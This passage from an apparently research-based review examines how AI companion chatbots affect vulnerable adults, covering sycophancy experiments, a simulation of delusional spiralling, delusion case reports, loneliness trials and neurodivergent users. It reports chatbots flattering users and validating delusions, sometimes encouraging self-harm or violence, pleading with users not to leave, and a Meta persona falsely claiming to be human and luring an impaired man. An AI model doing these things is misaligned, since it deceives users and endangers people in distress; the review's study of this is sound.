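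The role-play defence doesn't apply to most of the interface, because the company's decisions about how large to make the subscribe button and where to put the daily reward aren't part of a story.

### What is known about vulnerable adults

Neither research team tested vulnerable adults. The farewell experiments used general samples from an online panel, and in the audit by Rauh and colleagues, a researcher posed as a new male user. Rauh and colleagues also found users complaining of similar problems, such as unclear prices, in Google Play reviews of the five apps, but they did not single out vulnerable reviewers or test how the designs changed anyone's behaviour. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, De Freitas says of the tactics that "no one should feel like they're immune to this". The results support that warning for adults in general, but they don't show that distressed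 or isolated adults are affected more.

These features may affect vulnerable adults more strongly. Someone with nobody else to talk to gives up more by ending a conversation, and someone who finds it hard to control spending, for example during a manic episode, would be at greater risk from random card draws and a currency that hides prices. The messages may instead hurt some people without making them stay longer. One participant in the farewell research wrote on Reddit that Jessie's reply reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if the relationship ended.

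Companies are better placed than outside researchers to find out whether these features affect vulnerable users more. According to Rauh and colleagues, Replika's sign-up process includes a long survey that covers the new user's mental health. If Replika keeps the answers, it could check whether people who reported problems stay longer after the chatbot pleads with them not to leave, or spend more.

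## How agreement affects beliefs and adults in distress

An AI companion that keeps someone talking has many chances to agree with them. Agreement is often kind and sometimes correct, but when someone brings up a fear or suspicion that needs checking, a companion that endorses it makes them more confident in it without giving them any new evidence.

### A suspicion that grows over four messages

Suppose an office worker called Daniel, who lives alone, starts to distrust his colleague Priya. The table shows four messages he sends to his AI companion over a week, each with a sycophantic reply and a reply that acknowledges his feelings without confirming his belief.

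| What Daniel tells the companion | A reply that agrees | A reply that acknowledges the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: Priya left him off an email, and he wonders whether she meant to. | It sounds deliberate, and he should trust his instincts. | That would hurt. People also forget names, so has it happened before? |
| Tuesday: Priya is cutting him out, and two people stopped talking when he walked in. | This fits the pattern, and they were probably discussing him. | That sounds uncomfortable. He knows that they stopped talking, but not why. |
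| Thursday: The whole team is in on it, and he has barely slept. | He can see what others miss, and no wonder he is exhausted. | Nights of worry wear anyone out and make people harder to read. Is there a colleague he trusts? |
| Sunday: He is certain that Priya wants him fired, and he will confront her in front of everyone. | He deserves the truth, and the companion can help him write what to say. | He can take this seriously and still wait. Could he sleep first, then talk to a friend or a doctor? |

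Daniel's evidence hardly changes during the week. He has one email and one awkward silence, but the companion keeps agreeing with him. On Tuesday he states as fact what he only wondered about on Monday, and the companion then responds to the more confident version.

The conversation history also makes further agreement more likely, because a third reply calling Priya's behaviour deliberate follows naturally from two earlier ones. If the app stores a note that "Priya is undermining Daniel", later conversations start with his suspicion recorded as fact.

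The replies in the last column separate what Daniel saw from what he concluded, and direct him to people who could help him check. They don't tell him he is wrong, because Priya may really be undermining him and the companion cannot verify whether she is.

### Experiments on agreement and judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 widely used models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

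The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with an agreeing or a disapproving chatbot. The table shows how much agreement, compared with criticism, shifted their answers on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
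|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, discussed in a live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant steps such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller for real disputes, but one point on a seven-point scale is a large effect for one short conversation. Participants also trusted the agreeing chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Neither a warm tone nor an AI label changed the effect on their judgement, so telling Daniel that his companion is software might not protect him.

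These experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so agreement may have raised people's confidence, disapproval may have lowered it, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In that test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

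The same team ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 US adults discussed personal problems with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot every other day or, in a control group, used no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than users of the neutral one and intended more strongly to act on its advice, but they were not significantly more certain of their views and showed no less intellectual humility. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. For ordinary adults, repeated agreement may therefore do more to encourage them to bring other problems to the chatbot than to make them more certain of any one opinion.

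A sycophantic chatbot can make people's decisions less extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet the choices of people with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would move those choices further apart.

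When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it did less to bring people's views together, but left them no further apart than having no chatbot did. They think participants learned something useful from its arguments and discounted its flattery. This explanation is less reassuring in Daniel's case, because a chatbot has a good deal of information about the stock market, but all its information about Priya comes from him.

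### How a rational person could spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated the loop to test whether careful reasoning would prevent it. An ideal Bayesian is someone who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts out 50% confident in each answer. In the simulation, the true answer is that they are safe. Each round has four steps:

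1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
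4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot chose fairly.

Each report multiplies the odds in favour of the answer it supports by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Four reports in a row for the false answer would raise her confidence in it from 50% to about 84%, and 12 would raise it above 99%. The researchers call confidence above 99% a catastrophic delusional spiral. As her confidence grows, she voices the false belief more often, and a sycophantic chatbot then supports it more often.

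The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), catastrophic spirals were very rare. They were significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 they affected half the simulated users. For comparison, the researchers cite an evaluation that found leading models were sycophantic about 50% to 70% of the time.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence made spirals less common but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which evidence to report. When the user states the false belief, an impartial chatbot supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic but truthful chatbot can support it whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence does, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The user then hears more evidence for the false belief than against it, even though every statement is true.

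Warning users about sycophancy also helped but did not fully protect them. When π was between 0.1 and 0.5, warned users still spiralled more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. Above that, the flattery was obvious enough for them to discount it. Chandra and colleagues describe two press cases that are consistent with this partial protection. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusions continued.

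The simulation shows that the loop can occur without any flaw in the user's reasoning, but it does not measure how often this happens to real people. The simulated user also has no other source of information, such as a newspaper or a relative. This is unrealistic for most adults but closer to the situation of someone who has nobody else to ask, so isolation could plausibly make the loop more dangerous.

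### Whether attachment makes advice more persuasive

Many worries about AI companions depend on the assumption that people take more advice from a chatbot they are attached to. Few experiments are relevant, and most found little or no effect. They tested memory, warmth or familiarity, which are not the same as attachment.

In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Participants felt closer to it each day and became more willing to follow its advice. Closeness may have made the advice more persuasive, or people may simply have grown used to the chatbot. Giving the chatbot memories of earlier conversations or information from a survey did not make people feel closer to it or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final test about uses for a household object. People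 whose chatbot had memory did accept slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this was an exploratory result.

Warmth made an assistant less persuasive in an experiment reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). The 407 participants were asked whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier, and the assistant then argued against the experts. It was most persuasive when its tone was neutral and it did not refer to the person's background. Adding greetings, praise and emojis made it less persuasive, unless it also tailored its explanations to the person. In every version, most people who had approved the budget changed their minds. However, a few emojis in one conversation are very different from a year of confiding in a companion.

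Familiarity with a chatbot had little effect in the longest experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports on 3,160 people who had already used a custom chatbot for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, some of their chatbots covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation with another chatbot that argued the point openly moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

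The covert version was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics, 40% of those assigned to the covert version never encountered the topic. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot they had been using for weeks. A version instructed to praise social media moved their views by 0.168 standard deviations, and part of the effect remained three weeks later.

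Openings like this are common with a companion, because its user may raise the same fear every night. The small effect of covert political persuasion is therefore little reassurance about Daniel. It also doesn't show that attachment would make him easier to persuade. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, so a chatbot's influence may depend more on seeming impartial than on the user's attachment to it.

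None of these experiments specifically recruited people who were in distress or already attached to a companion. To test the assumption directly, researchers could ask established users and newcomers to consider the same advice, some of it bad, from the same companion. Long-term users may differ from newcomers in other ways, so a better study would also randomly vary something that strengthens the user's bond with the companion.

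### Delusions, mania and suicidal crises

A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. Delusions are common in psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. They can also occur in mania, a period of unusually high energy and little need for sleep. Media reports often use "AI psychosis" for any delusion that involves a chatbot, but a delusion alone is not enough to diagnose psychosis.

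*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large collection of cases. It analyses 185 reports submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. The median age was 35, and 13 reports concerned people under 18. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot but accounted for only 20% of cases. Most people had used ChatGPT.

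Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. More than half of all the reports described social isolation, 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four people close to a user reported a death by suicide. The reports came from people who came forward about harm, and nobody verified them. They help show what can happen, but not how common it is.

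*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who had reported psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% presented the chatbot as sentient.

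Conversations tended to continue for much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. These bonds may have kept people talking, or people who talked for longer may have formed stronger bonds. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users expressed them.

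Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no evidence of delusions and had no comparison group of ordinary users. The 80% figure therefore cannot show that these chatbots were unusually sycophantic. Some of the logs also came through the Human Line Project, so the two studies may include some of the same people and are not fully independent evidence.

Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. These records come from clinicians instead of volunteers, but they miss anyone who never saw a psychiatrist or never mentioned a chatbot to one.

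Companies can observe far more people than researchers can. Besides the 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the 0.15% share still held at the 900 million weekly users that Morrin and colleagues cite for early 2026, it would represent about 1.35 million people. These estimates are based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses. They also can't establish that ChatGPT caused any of these crises, because many people in a group that large would be in crisis in any given week without it.

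### Triggering, worsening and heavier use by people already ill

A chatbot might trigger an illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an existing one. Someone who is becoming ill might also use a chatbot more because they can't sleep, feel alone or have ideas that nobody else will discuss. All three can produce the same history of heavy use followed by a breakdown.

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes the case of a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history. She was caring for an often sick toddler, preparing to return to a demanding job and unhappy in her marriage. About a year before she needed treatment, she began discussing the marriage with a chatbot. At first she felt better and more understood. Her use then grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she spoke to her husband less.

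One woman decided that her husband must secretly be writing a chatbot's replies because they were so close to what she wanted to hear from him. She later came to fear surveillance and to feel that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed. Her doctors gave her antipsychotic medication and psychotherapy, helped her sleep, explained how chatbots work and reduced her use of them. She recovered over several weeks.

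The chatbot supplied the content of her delusion. It may also have helped to cause the illness by taking up time she would otherwise have spent sleeping or talking to people who could have questioned her belief. But she was also under severe stress, her mother had a history of depression, and her growing reliance on the chatbot could have been an early sign of the illness. Her recovery doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed to the illness, because she received all of the treatments together. Treuer and Incze say that the case cannot establish a cause.

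Morrin and colleagues' reports have the same limitation. The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 44.9% of them and a worsening of an existing one in 11.4%. This seems to suggest that triggering a new illness is more common than worsening an existing one, but the clinicians often disagreed about which cases were new, and short accounts by relatives can easily miss early symptoms. About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis.

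In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition. The case reports, chat logs and survey reports published since then make it harder to dismiss the possibility that chatbots worsen delusions in some people. They do not overturn the finding, because none compares similar people who did and did not use a chatbot. Seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 allege dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide, according to Moore and colleagues, but these allegations are not evidence of cause.

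The lack of clear evidence also offers little reassurance. Psychosis is rare, so a trial with a few thousand healthy volunteers could easily miss a small increase in risk, and researchers could not ethically give a sycophantic companion to people in the early stages of psychosis. A more practical study would follow people at high risk of psychosis and record their sleep, symptoms and chatbot use each week to see which changed first.

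### Users who credit a companion with interrupting suicidal thoughts

Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3%, or about 30 people, credited it with interrupting suicidal thoughts. They were a small share of the sample, but the benefit to them may have been enormous.

The survey does not show how many of them would have come through the crisis anyway. It also covered people who were using Replika, so it would tend to miss those who had left because it made them worse. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) notes that the survey does not establish causal effects on wellbeing. The reports of harm that Morrin and colleagues analysed have much the same weakness. They also rely on people's own explanations of what happened, so it would be inconsistent to accept one set of accounts as proof and dismiss the other.

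The evidence of benefit is better for a chatbot designed for therapy. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which symptoms fell more among people who used such a chatbot than among those on a waiting list. These results may not apply to a companion app designed for friendship or romance.

People who turn to chatbots for mental health support are often already in contact with professionals. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed 349 users in Belgium, most of whom were or had been in treatment. One of the 276 respondents from the general public wrote in suicide prevention as an additional use. Respondents were not asked about this directly, so the true number could be higher.

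The survey also included 73 psychology students. Of the 42 who were or had been in treatment, 35 had not told their therapist about their conversations with chatbots. A therapist who doesn't know about these conversations can't ask whether the chatbot is calming or confirming a patient's fears.

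## How companions affect lonely and isolated adults

Loneliness is the feeling of having less companionship than one wants, whereas isolation means having few people to turn to. An adult can experience either without the other. An AI companion could ease loneliness without adding anyone to a person's life, so studies of the same product can reach different conclusions depending on whether they measure loneliness or human contact.

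### Relief, substitution and reverse causation

Suppose Alan, 68, has moved to a new town after a divorce and talks to a companion app every evening. The app might help him get back in touch with people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) summarises research finding that lonely people tend to watch for signs of rejection and expect encounters to go badly. An hour of patient conversation with the app could leave Alan calmer and make it easier for him to ring a former colleague.

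The app might instead take the place of people. Loneliness is unpleasant, which pushes people to seek company. If the app relieves that feeling every evening, a lonely user may never join the local choir. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, add that chatbots make only superficial requests of their users, who therefore miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for them. Users might then start to find friendships demanding.

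Or the app may do neither. Alan's evenings were empty before he downloaded it, and he may use it most in his worst weeks. A survey would then find that heavy users were lonelier even if the app had no effect on anyone. Companion apps do seem to attract lonely people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found mentions of loneliness in 19.5% of Replika's app reviews but only 0.4% of ChatGPT's.

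### How the experiments differ

Experiments can help separate these possibilities because researchers, not users, decide who talks to the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues tested a single chat and then a week of daily ones. Li, Folk and colleagues (*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, 2026) assigned students to two weeks with either a chatbot or a fellow student. Guingrich and Graziano (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025) compared three weeks of Replika with three weeks of word games. The largest trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025) lasted four weeks and used ChatGPT.

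| Chatbot | People | Length | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study companion, used once | 227 online workers | 15 minutes | A human stranger, YouTube or doing nothing | Fell about as much as with the stranger |
| Study companion, used daily | 676 adults | 7 days | Only rating one's loneliness each day | Fell after each chat, but the relief did not build up |
| Supportive chatbot for students | 296 new university students | 2 weeks | Texting a fellow student, or a short journal | Fell only with the fellow student |
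| Replika | 155 adults | 3 weeks | Word games | No detectable difference |
| ChatGPT | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No detectable difference |

None of these trials specifically recruited lonely or isolated adults. New students may well be lonely, but unlike Alan, they live among people in the same position.

### Relief after a conversation

In the 15-minute experiment, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 out of 100 after a chat with the AI companion, and from 38.4 to 31.3 after a chat with a human stranger. Among people who spent the time doing nothing, it rose from 41.2 to 46.1. Watching YouTube lowered loneliness by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant, but that group had only 37 people. The evidence that a companion reduces loneliness more than doing nothing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so more than watching videos.

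The largest fall, almost 10 points, was among people who believed the chatbot was human. However, De Freitas and colleagues analysed only the 37% who believed the deception, and those people may have differed from the rest.

A later experiment with 1,381 people tested why companions reduce loneliness by comparing three chatbots built on the same underlying model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a caring companion, by 2.1 points with an unemotional assistant, and not at all with a chatbot that could only do tasks such as converting units. People felt much more "heard" by the companion (71 out of 100, against 25 for the assistant), and this feeling explained more of the companion's advantage than its conversational skill did. Warmth therefore seems to produce much of the comfort, though it can also make a chatbot less accurate.

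The comfort did not last long. During the week of daily chats, loneliness dropped by about 6 points with each chat, but most of that drop had reversed by the next day. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups, at least as fast among people who only rated their feelings as among those who used the chatbot. In a later review, De Freitas describes the benefit as acute rather than durable relief.

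### Several weeks of use

Over two weeks, the students who texted a randomly chosen classmate became less lonely, while those who texted the chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The university's own account, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026), quotes Li as saying that the researchers had expected the chatbot to help about as much as a classmate.

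De Freitas points out that the student pairs had already met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A classmate can also introduce someone to other friends. These differences make it harder to say why the classmate helped more, but some are real advantages of people over software and don't make the comparison unfair.

Guingrich and Graziano asked one group to use Replika and another to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the groups showed no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 78 people in each group, a rough calculation suggests the trial would often have missed an effect smaller than 0.45 standard deviations, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

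The one difference was that, after one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 1.5 in the other group). This might mean that the chatbot had made them want more human contact, or that it had left them unsatisfied. The difference had disappeared by the last day, and the questions didn't specify whose company people wanted.

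Users who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had improved their relationships with family and friends. But their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health had no detectable relation to how humanlike they thought it was. People's own accounts of how a companion has affected their social life may therefore be unreliable.

A few weeks of light use seems neither to reduce nor to increase the average adult's contact with other people. But ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of 19 Replika users who averaged two to three hours a day, and it is much more plausible that a companion would replace human contact at that level of use.

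### Heavy use in the ChatGPT trial

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice mode or an engaging voice mode, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. They detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Although the trial was randomised, this finding is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the kind of conversation and not the amount. For example, someone whose partner leaves during the trial may become lonelier and also chat more. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it, were also more dependent on it, but this is a correlation too.

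The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people in general more or less lonely. A better test of heavy use would vary how much people use a chatbot. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* describes a five-week study that came closer to this. Researchers encouraged 89 people to use an AI tool for social and emotional conversations, while another 60 used AI and the internet as usual. They report that perceived attachment to AI increased, but attachment alone doesn't make someone lonelier.

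### Why the results can all be right

A chat with a companion can relieve someone's loneliness for a short time without making them any less lonely the following evening. De Freitas and colleagues measured changes in loneliness within minutes, while the longer trials looked for changes that built up over weeks. Li, whose trial found no lasting benefit from the chatbot, told 404 Media that people feel better right after an interaction. The month-long trial of warm and cool chatbots found a small lift in mood but no improvement in social health.

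The comparison group matters as much as the timing. A chatbot may at once be better than sitting alone, no better than writing in a journal and worse than talking to a classmate. The relevant comparison depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. Time with a chatbot could keep a new student from making a friend, whereas a housebound man who is awake at three in the morning may have nobody to text.

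An isolated adult might still do better with human help during the day. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers reduced people's loneliness by telephoning them for about ten minutes, two to five times a week. Chatbots appeal largely because services like this need staff and money, but it is fairer to compare a chatbot with this programme than with no company at all, since the programme is something an isolated adult could have.

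Dunigan Folk, one of Li's co-authors, suggested to 404 Media that chatbots could be like "social junk food", pleasant in the moment but less nourishing than people. The comparison fits someone who skips dinner with friends to chat with a bot. For someone who has no friends to see, a chatbot may be more like a painkiller, because temporary relief is worth having even if it doesn't cure anything.

### Which comes first, loneliness or use

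Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed the same people repeatedly over 12 months, which gives some evidence about the order of events, and found a link in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness. Folk told 404 Media that the pattern suggests a negative feedback loop and would be consistent with people replacing human relationships. He cautioned against calling it a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots. Redundancy or bereavement could have both effects. The study supports taking seriously the possibility that loneliness leads to chatbot use, but it does not rule out harm from the chatbot.

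A single survey tells us less about what came first but more about why people use companions. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. People with fewer close contacts were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it. Those who gave this reason reported lower well-being, especially if they used the app intensively or confided in it a great deal.

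More intensive use went with higher well-being, so the amount of use alone doesn't explain the pattern. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that having few contacts mattered less for people who used chatbots for company, as would be expected if chatbots made up for missing friends. Their measure of well-being also included loneliness and social support, so a low score may partly reflect the isolation that led someone to the app.

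### Whether loneliness strengthens dependence

Lonely people might benefit most from a companion and also find it hardest to give up. For *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China, recruited through online communities for companion users. People who saw their companion as more humanlike felt more accepted, capable and free to express themselves when using it. They also reported more problematic dependence, such as failed attempts to cut down.

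Across the whole sample, the link between having these needs met and being dependent was stronger for lonelier people (a standardised slope of 0.41) than for less lonely people (0.23). But this result relied heavily on 83 people who mostly used a product other than the survey's five named companion platforms. Among the 583 users of Maoxiang, Zhumengdao, Xingye, Replika and Character.AI, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. It could still be real, but this survey is weak evidence that companion apps are more likely to make lonely people dependent.

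The link between seeing a companion as human and depending on it was stronger, though the questions used to measure the two overlap. The dependence scale included feeling that the companion "really understands me as a person", and the scale for humanlike qualities also covered understanding, so someone who felt understood would score higher on both.

Other traits may matter as much as loneliness, or more. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who wanted company more at the start later saw Replika as more humanlike, but lonelier people did not. Liu and colleagues found that anxiety about being rejected or abandoned strengthened the link with dependence about as much as loneliness did. A lonely person who has given up on company may be less drawn in by a companion than a sociable person who badly wants company.

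Other evidence is more favourable to companions. Liu and colleagues cite a large survey of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among lonelier people. This fits the idea that companions help those who lack other support, though happier lonely people may also be more willing to try one. The finding is also compatible with a greater risk of dependence, because a person could feel better with a companion and still struggle to do without it.

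### Older adults, bereavement and smaller social circles

Retirement, illness and the deaths of friends can quickly shrink an older person's social circle. Chen and colleagues surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, between March and May 2026. In the previous three months, 168 of them had used AI for company, for emotional reassurance or to share everyday experiences. Most of these users used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant. About a quarter of the 168 needed help to operate an app.

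Companion users had fewer family members and friends to turn to than non-users but were less lonely. After adjustment for age, health, income, education and other circumstances, they scored 1.2 points lower on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. The gap was 1.6 points for people with relatively few human contacts and 0.7 for those with relatively many. It may have been smaller for people with more contacts because they had less loneliness to relieve.

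Among users, those who depended more on AI were lonelier. Chen and colleagues measured dependence on a five-point scale, asking whether people relied on AI to calm themselves, felt unsettled when it was unavailable, found it hard to stop using it and struggled to manage their emotions without it. Each extra point of dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness. A two-point difference in dependence corresponded to a larger difference in loneliness than the one between users and non-users.

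These results could mean that companions comfort many older people while a dependent minority fares badly, or that companions have no effect. Users were better educated and more confident with phones. The researchers also recruited participants through community health centres and did not measure their loneliness before they began using AI.

Bereavement had one of the clearest associations with loneliness. The 76 people who had lost someone in the past year scored about 0.9 points higher for loneliness than others in similar circumstances. Bereaved companion users also scored about 1.1 points higher than other users. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a companion eases grief or prolongs it, and a one-time survey would be a poor way to find out. A widow may value having someone to tell about her day and still miss her husband, whether the company comes from software or neighbours.

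### Cognitive impairment and "Big sis Billie"

Most people who grieve for an AI companion or feel comforted by one know that it is software. An adult with dementia or the after-effects of a stroke may not be able to keep that in mind, particularly if the chatbot denies being software.

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose thinking had declined after a stroke and who had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. Wongbandue talked on Facebook Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The conversation became romantic, and the chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real person, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York.

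In March 2025 he packed a suitcase and set off to meet her, although his wife tried to stop him. While hurrying to catch a train in the dark, he fell and injured his head and neck. He died after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment to Reuters on his death.

The chatbot did not cause the fall directly, but it had given him a false reason for the journey. The conversation carried a notice that AI had generated the messages. To accept this, he would have had to disbelieve a character that kept claiming to be human, in a conversation he was enjoying. He was not isolated, since he lived with his wife and had family who tried to protect him. His case shows how a false claim to be human can endanger someone with impaired judgement, but not how often this happens.

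The loneliness research is little help in estimating that risk. Chen and colleagues included only people who could give informed consent and answer the questionnaire, and De Freitas and colleagues excluded anyone who failed their comprehension checks. These rules help produce reliable answers, but they tend to exclude the people most likely to believe a chatbot that claims to be real. Mild impairment also covers a wide range of abilities, and many people who have it can understand and enjoy a companion.

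### Telling comfort from harmful dependence

Hours of use may not reliably indicate harm. In the Guangzhou survey, how often people used AI was not clearly related to their loneliness once the researchers accounted for dependence.

Changes in contact with other people would be more informative than a loneliness score. If Alan rings his former colleague more often after a few months with the app, the app probably isn't displacing human contact and may be helping. If he starts declining invitations he used to accept, he could be losing valuable contact even if his loneliness score falls. His own wishes matter too, because he may be glad to drop an acquaintance he never liked. Researchers would need a record of his calls and visits from before he began using the app, since his social circle may already have been small and led him to start.

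A user's ability to stop also matters. Enjoying the app every night is different from repeatedly trying and failing to skip a night. Liu and colleagues asked whether users had tried and failed to cut down, and whether they put the companion ahead of real people. These questions are more useful than asking whether someone feels attached.

An outage would be another test. Some disappointment is normal when any source of comfort disappears, and people who lose a companion for good may grieve. It would be more worrying if a few hours without the app left Alan unable to calm down, sleep or contact anyone else. Researchers could compare how users cope during unplanned outages with their mood on ordinary days, without having to take anyone's companion away.

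Spending can reveal a loss of control that a person doesn't mention. A monthly subscription that Alan has budgeted for may be good value if it makes his evenings better. Repeated purchases that he regrets, or that leave him short of money for food, suggest a problem. The dependence scales used by Chen and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues don't measure spending, but companies that sell subscriptions could check their own payment records.

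## How companions affect neurodivergent adults

Many autistic people and people with ADHD mask, which means they hide traits that others might judge, such as bluntness or fidgeting. This can make company exhausting, even for adults who have plenty of it. In *Diagnosis acceptance, masking, and perceived benefits and challenges*, a study of adults with one or both diagnoses, 83% scored high for masking at work or in education, 57% within their own families, and only 21% among people who shared their diagnosis. Some people can also stop masking when they talk to a chatbot.

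Autism and ADHD are different conditions, though some people have both. Autistic people communicate and socialise differently from most others, often prefer routine, and may find noise or touch overwhelming. People with ADHD have trouble regulating their attention and may be restless or impulsive. Neither diagnosis means a person is gullible. Researchers have published much more on chatbot use by autistic people than by people with ADHD.

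### Predictability, patience and freedom from masking

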